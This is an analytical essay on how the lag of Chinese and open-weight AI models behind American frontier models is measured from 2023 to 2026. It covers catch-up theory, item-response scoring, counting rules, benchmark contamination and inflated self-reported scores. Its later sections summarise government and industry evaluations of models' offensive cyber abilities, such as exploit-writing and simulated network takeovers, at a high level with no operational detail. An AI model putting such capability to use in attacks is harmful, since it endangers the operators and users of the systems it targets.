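Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that international relations scholars' belief in easy imitation is based on an era that is over. An imitator has an advantage only if foreign know-how spreads easily and the imitator can readily acquire the industrial base needed to use it. Both conditions held around 1900. The Japanese navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts. Imperial Germany also soon closed the gap with Britain's *Dreadnought*.

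Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a jet engine. Much of the knowledge needed to make such a system work is tacit. It lies in the experience of engineers and organisations rather than in documents, so a stolen blueprint doesn't convey it. Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China, which struggled between 1991 and 2018 to match the F-22 stealth fighter despite globalisation and extensive cyber espionage.

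In terms of the equations, they claim that complexity has lowered δ and that δ is close to zero for any country without an advanced industrial base. The second claim resembles Benhabib and Spiegel's threshold, and Abramovitz accepts much of it in his condition about social capability. The remaining disagreement is over whether a country as industrialised as China is still below the threshold for the most advanced systems.

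The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out in a reply, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), that export controls and intellectual property law also keep advanced technology from China, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states transfer technology voluntarily. If he is right, policy causes part of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity, and a government could lengthen or shorten that part. Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because a 1906 battleship and a stealth fighter differ in much more than their number of parts.

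According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a paper written to inform the US Department of Defense, the Chinese military devotes most of its technical attention and resources to adopting and integrating inventions from elsewhere. This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument about the most advanced weapons, but not with a general claim that copying no longer works.

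Some parts of AI are easy to copy and others are very hard. The weights of a trained model are a file, so a copy is exact, and its owner can run it without knowing how the developer trained it. The experience needed to train the next model is closer to the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, and the skill needed to make advanced chips is closer still. Still, a Chinese model matched GPT-4 in 14 months, so their argument evidently applies less to language models than to stealth fighters, at least so far.

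### What the terms correspond to in AI

The speed of the frontier, s, is the easiest term to measure, since it is the slope of the best score over time. The follower's own research, a, is the progress its laboratories would make if they learned nothing from the leader. It depends on their computing power, researchers and data. Nobody can observe it directly, because no serious laboratory works in isolation.

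The absorption rate, *δ*, covers every route by which the leader's advances reach the follower, including published papers, open-weight models, staff who change employers, distillation and espionage. It also depends on the follower's ability to use what it receives. Nelson and Phelps measured that ability by education, but average schooling matters little here compared with the few thousand or so people who can run large training projects. Those people need computing power to try out the methods they read about, so a chip export control would probably reduce *δ* as well as *a*.

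The two terms are also connected because doing research now makes a follower better able to absorb others' advances later. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal warned in 1990, in a line that Howitt and Mayer quote, that a lack of early investment in a field "may foreclose the future development of a technical capability" there. δ might therefore fall for a follower that relied entirely on copying.

In frontier AI, the counterpart of social capability is the ability to finance and organise very large projects. A government that pays for computing clusters when private investors will not would be doing what the Russian state did in Gerschenkron's account. Countries without clusters or a research workforce may be below Benhabib and Spiegel's threshold for building frontier models, and could fall further and further behind in building them. They can still download open-weight models, so their lag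 in access need not grow as well.

Any of the terms can change over time. In Gan's model, AI helps with AI research, and research with the same computing power is ten times as productive at the end of the period studied as at the beginning. The leader has better models, so it gets this boost first, and s rises before a. In Gan's illustrative figures, δ is about 0.106 a month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

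A measured lag cannot reveal a and δ separately, because many combinations produce the same number. Each of these three imaginary followers is six months behind:

| Own research relative to leader's progress (a/s) | Share of gap absorbed each month (δ) | Long-run lag if the leader's speed doubles | Lag added per year if absorption stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1/12 | 9 months | 6 months |
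| 0.8 | 1/30 | 18 months | 2.4 months |

A follower that only copies keeps the same lag when the leader accelerates, but stops advancing if copying becomes impossible. One that does most of its own research can advance without copying, but falls further behind when the leader accelerates. To tell which kind of follower a country is, an analyst needs to see how its lag responds when one of the terms changes. The frontier's speed almost doubled around April 2024, which is close to the change in the second-last column, but a follower's own research may have sped up at the same time.

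## How a gap in months is calculated

To calculate a gap in months, an analyst combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, then works out how long ago the leader's best score equaled the follower's current best. Small decisions at either step can change the answer by several months.

### From many benchmarks to one score

No single benchmark can track the frontier for long. The best models soon score close to 100 percent on it, and on a test hard enough for them, older models score zero. The ECI gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale, using 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The mathematics comes from item response theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

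1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 ECI points should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The same advance therefore raises the ARC-AGI score by more than twice as many percentage points as the WeirdML score.

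Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50 percent on X, a middle model scores 90 percent on X but 10 percent on Y, and a new model scores 50 percent on Y. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes ln 9 / 0.1 ≈ 22 points, so the middle model is 22 points above the old one. Going from 10 to 50 percent also takes 22 points, so the new model is 44 points above the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

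Real results never fit together so neatly, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this by least squares, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes carry little information. Neither version uses release dates, so the estimates don't depend on any assumption about how fast AI improves. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

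A single number doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that uses images. They also think their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A lag in ECI is therefore a lag in a particular mixture of skills, and a country could be further behind in some than in others.

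The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, applies item response theory to individual questions instead of average scores. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model of April 2026, CAISI (2026) gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty d, and models the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))). The formula has no slope parameter, so every question counts as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI runs the tests itself, with the same software and the same limits on how much text a model may process, and gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

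On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task in half of its attempts, GPT-5.5 should solve it in 14 out of 15.

CAISI fitted the scale to only 35 models, whereas an exam board usually has thousands of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. It found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when their abilities were unevenly spread. The difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is probably too big for this to matter, but the order of two models with similar scores is less certain.

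### Epoch AI's counting rules

To measure the gap between the United States and China, Epoch AI first lists, for each country, the models that had the country's highest ECI at release. It drops the first model on each list, because its data start in January 2023 and those two models were probably not at the true frontier. For each day, it then takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The time since that date is the day's backward lag. The headline figure is the average lag over all days, which was seven months for 2023 through 2025.

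A daily plot of the lag has a sawtooth shape. The lag is the time since the American frontier was last at the level of China's best model, so it grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. The new model matches a more recent American frontier, which can cut the lag by months.

If the United States is already ahead, a new American release has no immediate effect on the backward lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the level gap grew from about 6 points to almost 8, but the lag grew only by the three days that had passed since 20 April. A large advance by the leader affects the lag only later, if the follower takes longer than usual to respond.

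The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's table from that spring. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.00, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.45. Because Kimi K2.6 scores above GPT-5 but more than one point below Gemini 3 Pro, the last day on which the American frontier was no better than Kimi K2.6 was 17 November 2025. The backward lag on 20 April was therefore about five months. The time to match GPT-5 was 8.4 months, which is longer because GPT-5 and models of about the same strength remained the American frontier for 3.4 months.

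The one-point tolerance makes no difference to Kimi K2.6's own lag, but a large difference to the days before its release. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 7 April, scores 149.94, just 0.06 points less than GPT-5:

| Day in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Lag without tolerance | Lag with one-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | 8.0 months | 4.6 months |
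| 19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | 8.4 months | 5.0 months |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |

When the lag is calculated without the tolerance, Kimi K2.6 cut it by more than three months at once. The tolerance removes that drop because it counts GLM-5.1 as having already matched GPT-5.

CAISI's lag is closer to a time to match. CAISI calls a model a frontier model if it is better than every earlier model from the same country. It fits a straight line through each country's frontier models released since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to use reasoning (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical time from an American release to a Chinese release of equal capability. The lines smooth out the lag's rise and fall between releases, but they also produce a longer lag than Epoch AI's method would from the same scores.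 Suppose the leader releases a better model every three months, and the follower matches each one after eight. CAISI's method would give a lag of about eight months, while the backward lag would swing between five and eight months and average 6.5. Part of any difference between CAISI's figures and Epoch AI's therefore comes from measuring different things.

### How close counts as a match

To measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026, Epoch AI uses a statistical test instead of the fixed tolerance of one point. It repeatedly draws benchmark results at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI each time. If an open model beats an older closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. Under this rule, the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. The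 average would have been six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

Kimi K2.6 is an example of why the rule matters. Its score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.44 to 159.28, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 150.79 to 161.36. We can't tell from the overlap whether Kimi K2.6 passes the test, because the test compares the two models within each recalculation, and many errors raise or lower both scores together. If it passed against Gemini 3 Pro and the American models of December 2025, and failed only against those of 5 February, its lag on the day of release would be 2.4 months instead of five.

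The 5 percent rule always favors the follower. A model with few test results also passes it more easily, because its score varies more from one recalculation to the next. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the overall cyber score of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Six months is therefore the better central estimate for early 2026, and four months is nearer the lower end of the range consistent with the data.

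Revised scores can affect the lag as much as the choice of rule. Epoch AI fits all its data together, so new results can shift the score of a model that hasn't changed. In its table from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points behind OpenAI's o3. By spring 2026, the difference was 0.8 points, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. For 1 December 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, the lag would be seven and a half months on the old scores but could be less than four on the new ones. A lag published for a recent date is therefore provisional.

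In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the open-closed gap by measuring the horizontal distance between the two curves at each ECI level and averaging over levels, which gave 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. This method weights every level equally, whereas an average over days gives more weight to levels where the follower was stuck for a long time. The increase to four months in 2026 is small enough that the change of method could explain it.

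### When the open-closed gap can stand in for the gap between countries

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models more often than the gap between the United States and China. The two gaps are the same if the best closed model is American and the best open model is Chinese and better than any closed Chinese model. These conditions were all met on 20 April 2026. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with open weights, scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model that Alibaba released on the same day.

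The gap between open and closed models differed from China's lag behind the United States in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The open-closed gap had disappeared, but China's lag never fell below four months by Epoch AI's count. The two gaps also differed before Llama 3.1, when open Chinese models were considerably further behind than open models in general. They have been nearly identical since that summer, but would separate again if an American company released the best open model or if Chinese companies kept their best models closed.

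### Tests that flatter the follower

Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, because the questions are on the internet and may end up in its training data. Preparing a model for a private benchmark is much harder. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open models in 2026 were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 comparisons, each measuring the time between the first closed model passing a certain score, usually a multiple of 5 percent, and the first open model doing so. They are times to match, so they should be longer than a backward lag. But the same method produced both figures, so this cannot explain why the gap is almost twice as long on private tests.

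The most likely explanation is that developers prepare their models for public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more. But private tests can exaggerate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. American developers also have more access to some private tests than Chinese developers do. OpenAI, for example, has had access to problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Because of these flaws, which affect only some of the private tests, the true gap could be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

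The size of the gap can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set of benchmarks, which CAISI fixed in advance and which includes private tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

The results for programming show that preparation may not be the whole story:

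| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on the private one, PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from those a little below them, in which case a model could do much worse on it without having been tuned for the public test.

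Scores reported by developers are another source of error. Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, compared 194 of them with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval of 3.5 to 6.6. For a model near the middle of the range, a 5-point difference in score corresponds to about 1 ECI point on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and 2.5 on a shallow one like WeirdML. At the recent frontier pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is roughly one to two months of progress.

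American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated their scores (p = 0.29), though 194 pairs may be too few to detect a modest difference. If they overstate equally, comparing one developer's claims with another's doesn't favor either country. But comparing a Chinese developer's claims with independent tests of American models makes the gap look one or two months too short.

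### Models without a score

The leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and an unreleased model rarely has enough public results for an ECI score. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased and gives it no score. Withholding models distorts the calculated lag only if one country's laboratories do it for longer than the other's. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait, so no one can correct for it precisely.

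Missing scores can also make the gap look too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no ECI score a month after its release. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models had too few results to be scored. This error usually disappears once testers catch up. But a model that its developer never releases may never be scored.

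### Why a gap of 2.7 percent can also be several months

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the United States only 2.7 percent ahead of China, which seems hard to reconcile with a lag of many months. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, was rated 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

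That percentage has no useful meaning, because Arena's scale, like the ECI, has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, no vote would change, but the gap would become 8.4 percent. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead gives the American model odds of 10^(39/400) ≈ 1.25 to 1, so voters should prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. Many of their questions are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, which would keep the gap small even if one model were much better at difficult work.

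Donahue's comparison of three measures has the same problem. The American lead was 1.4 percent on a score based only on independent tests, about 3 to 5 percent on the ECI, and up to 6.8 percent on a weighted average of 14 benchmarks. Donahue attributes the smallest figure to the removal of inflated self-reported scores. But if developers in both countries inflate their scores equally, removing the inflation should hardly affect the gap. Much of the difference between the three figures may instead come from the scales. On the ECI, a lead of 8 points out of 158 is 5 percent, but the same 8 points would be 14 percent if Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150.

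The gap in months is the lead in points divided by the number of points the best score gains per month on the same scale. For instance, if the best Arena rating rose by 80 points a year, a lead of 39 points would equal about six months. A lead that voters barely notice can thus take the follower half a year to close.

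## The gap between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

American companies built every model that set the frontier from 2023 through 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's backward lag in those years averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. Published estimates for 2026 range from about 1 to 10 months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests, and most estimates for general capability fall between 3 and 8 months.

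### GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The gap reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. OpenAI opened a new gap on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025.

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, the first closed model with an equal or higher score on the Progress Index. Raschka used this index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, because it puts models from different years on one scale. The lag for each open-weight model runs from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. A Chinese company thus needed a little over four months to match the first reasoning model, compared with 14 months for GPT-4.

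Other evidence puts R1 close to the frontier. It scores 139.3 on the ECI, about 5 points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than 2 points below o3-mini, which OpenAI released 11 days after R1. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open and closed models on 17 public and private benchmarks, found that the gap between them was smallest around that time. Estimates for a single model can still differ. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B 71 days behind at its release, whereas Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model.

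### Chinese scores stall in late 2025

Chinese models made almost no progress on the ECI in the second half of 2025, while American models kept improving. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table at the end of that year, and the level gap compares the best Chinese and American models available at each date:

| Date in 2025 | New Chinese model | Best American model | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
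| 25 July | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3) | Grok 4 (147.4) | 2.2 points |
| September | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 4.7 points |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking (145.1) | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 5.1 points |
| 1 December | DeepSeek-V3.2 (144.6) | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 8.7 points |

The four Chinese scores are well within each other's margins of error, so their order means little. Epoch AI later placed DeepSeek-V3.2 closer to the American models, which would make the gap in December somewhat smaller.

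CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that Chinese developers had caught up on exam questions but were still behind on work that takes many steps. The model scored 93 percent on a set of mathematics contest problems, slightly above GPT-5's 92 percent, and was within a point of GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software, it scored 56 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5 and 67 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old.

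### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the dispute over eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI published its estimate that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. That figure averages over fields with very different gaps:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
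| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, and there are reasons to be wary of CAISI's longer figure. CAISI belongs to the US government, which has an interest in how the race looks. It built two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, the hacking challenges and the programming test PortBench. It keeps PortBench private, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the evaluation. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking challenges and statistically estimated V4 Pro's results on the rest.

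CAISI took several steps to make the comparison fair. It chose its tests in advance and ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. When it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 two months later, it used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics problems; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

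Evidence from outside government also supports CAISI's estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, which is at least as long as CAISI's. In the comments on that post, its author expected V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than the early results indicated. One reader calculated that V4 Pro would match American models either five months older or eight to nine months older, depending on the score threshold, and the author agreed.

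Epoch AI's data agree with CAISI's result more closely than their headline numbers do. Both organisations put the best Chinese model they had scored that month, V4 Pro for CAISI and Kimi K2.6 for Epoch AI, at about the level of GPT-5. CAISI's eight months are counted from GPT-5's release, whereas Kimi K2.6's backward lag of five months is counted from the release of the first clearly better American model. CAISI and DeepSeek disagree more seriously. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the independent tests support CAISI's lower rating.

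CAISI's method can also produce a lag shorter than eight months. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were only 37 and seven days old, in Arena's tests of web page design. Until then, US officials and AI executives had been reassured by estimates that the US led by six to 12 months.

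The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, examined the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which the model uses software tools to complete a task. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long texts, and the only mathematics was in a vision test and two general knowledge tests. The list supports a claim of near-parity in coding but not in general capability.

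Kimi K3's estimated lag behind American models depended on the index. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index that Raschka used, it scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, or 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The lower number in each range is the backward lag, which counts from the first American model that was better.

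The ECI is probably the better guide to general capability. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and its weights don't reflect how hard each test is. Kimi K3 also did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. But the Intelligence Index measures skills that many customers pay for, so a short lag on it matters commercially.

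On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was well below the leading American models at hacking. Their main test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, using 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. These results are strong evidence of a gap in hacking, but they don't show whether Kimi K3 had caught up in other fields, which the two institutes did not test.

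### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap in December 2026

According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models. Chinese companies released mainly lighter, cheaper models in the same period. A Chinese column, 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), described growing doubts about whether Chinese companies could keep up now that American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

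Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Raschka calculates that the model matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The lag was therefore 52 days when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, and it grew only because time passed, to 64 days when they could download the model and 93 days on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with open weights, was 177 days behind.

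Raschka counts from the first closed model that was at least as good, so the result is never shorter than the backward lag. The figure also compares open models with closed ones, so a closed Chinese model stronger than K3.1 Pro would make the gap between the countries even smaller.

The gap looked smaller on the Intelligence Index at first. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Opus 5.5 had come out in September, so the backward lag was three to eight weeks. The level gap between open and closed models had just fallen from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, the best closed models were again 11 to 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so a report of near-parity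 can go out of date within six weeks.

A three-month lag also covers more progress than it used to. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 160 on the ECI. Fable 5.1 scored 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to the newsletter's November issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The frontier thus rose 14 points in about five months, as much as it previously rose in a year. If K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on the ECI too, it is 8 points behind Fable 5.2, as far behind the frontier as the best open models were in spring.

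K3.1 Pro may also have matched Claude Mythos Preview earlier than forecast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but released it only to selected organisations. In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, assuming an ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro is equal to Fable 5.1, it would have reached that level in October, after six and a half months. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro is needed to confirm this, because Kimi K3 looked weaker on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis' tests.

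### The gap in hacking

The lag in cyber capability has been about four to seven months in 2026, but it depends on whether the test consists of short problems or one long attack. AISI used both. Its 70 narrow tasks range from problems for a data analyst with no security training to ones that call for ten years of experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The long test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model must complete 32 steps to take over the network, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

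| Open-weight model | Result on narrow tasks | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, is for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro was further behind on the long attack, since Sonnet 4.5 was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such tests. A model that stalls partway might lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it might lose track of a long plan. The second explanation would fit CAISI's results, in which Chinese models match American ones on exam questions but not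 on long programming tasks.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on the same simulated network without closing it. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so completing the attack doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

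Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, then became the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cyber tests, and it put the model six to seven months behind closed models in October. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Epoch AI's researchers also used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

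AISI warned in July that its lag estimate might not apply to the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Followers seem to have matched much of that jump after the usual lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic first announced with Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the results from Irregular and Epoch AI support the same conclusion.

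The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. This puts the lag at four to five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the test measures what is available to the public and could overstate how far behind Moonshot's researchers are.

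### Does each new method reopen the gap?

The research firm SemiAnalysis explains the record as a cycle. A leading American laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history into three eras and test the models of each era on four benchmarks typical of it. They conclude that open models take half as long in each era to match its first closed model:

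| Era | First closed model | First open model to match it | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

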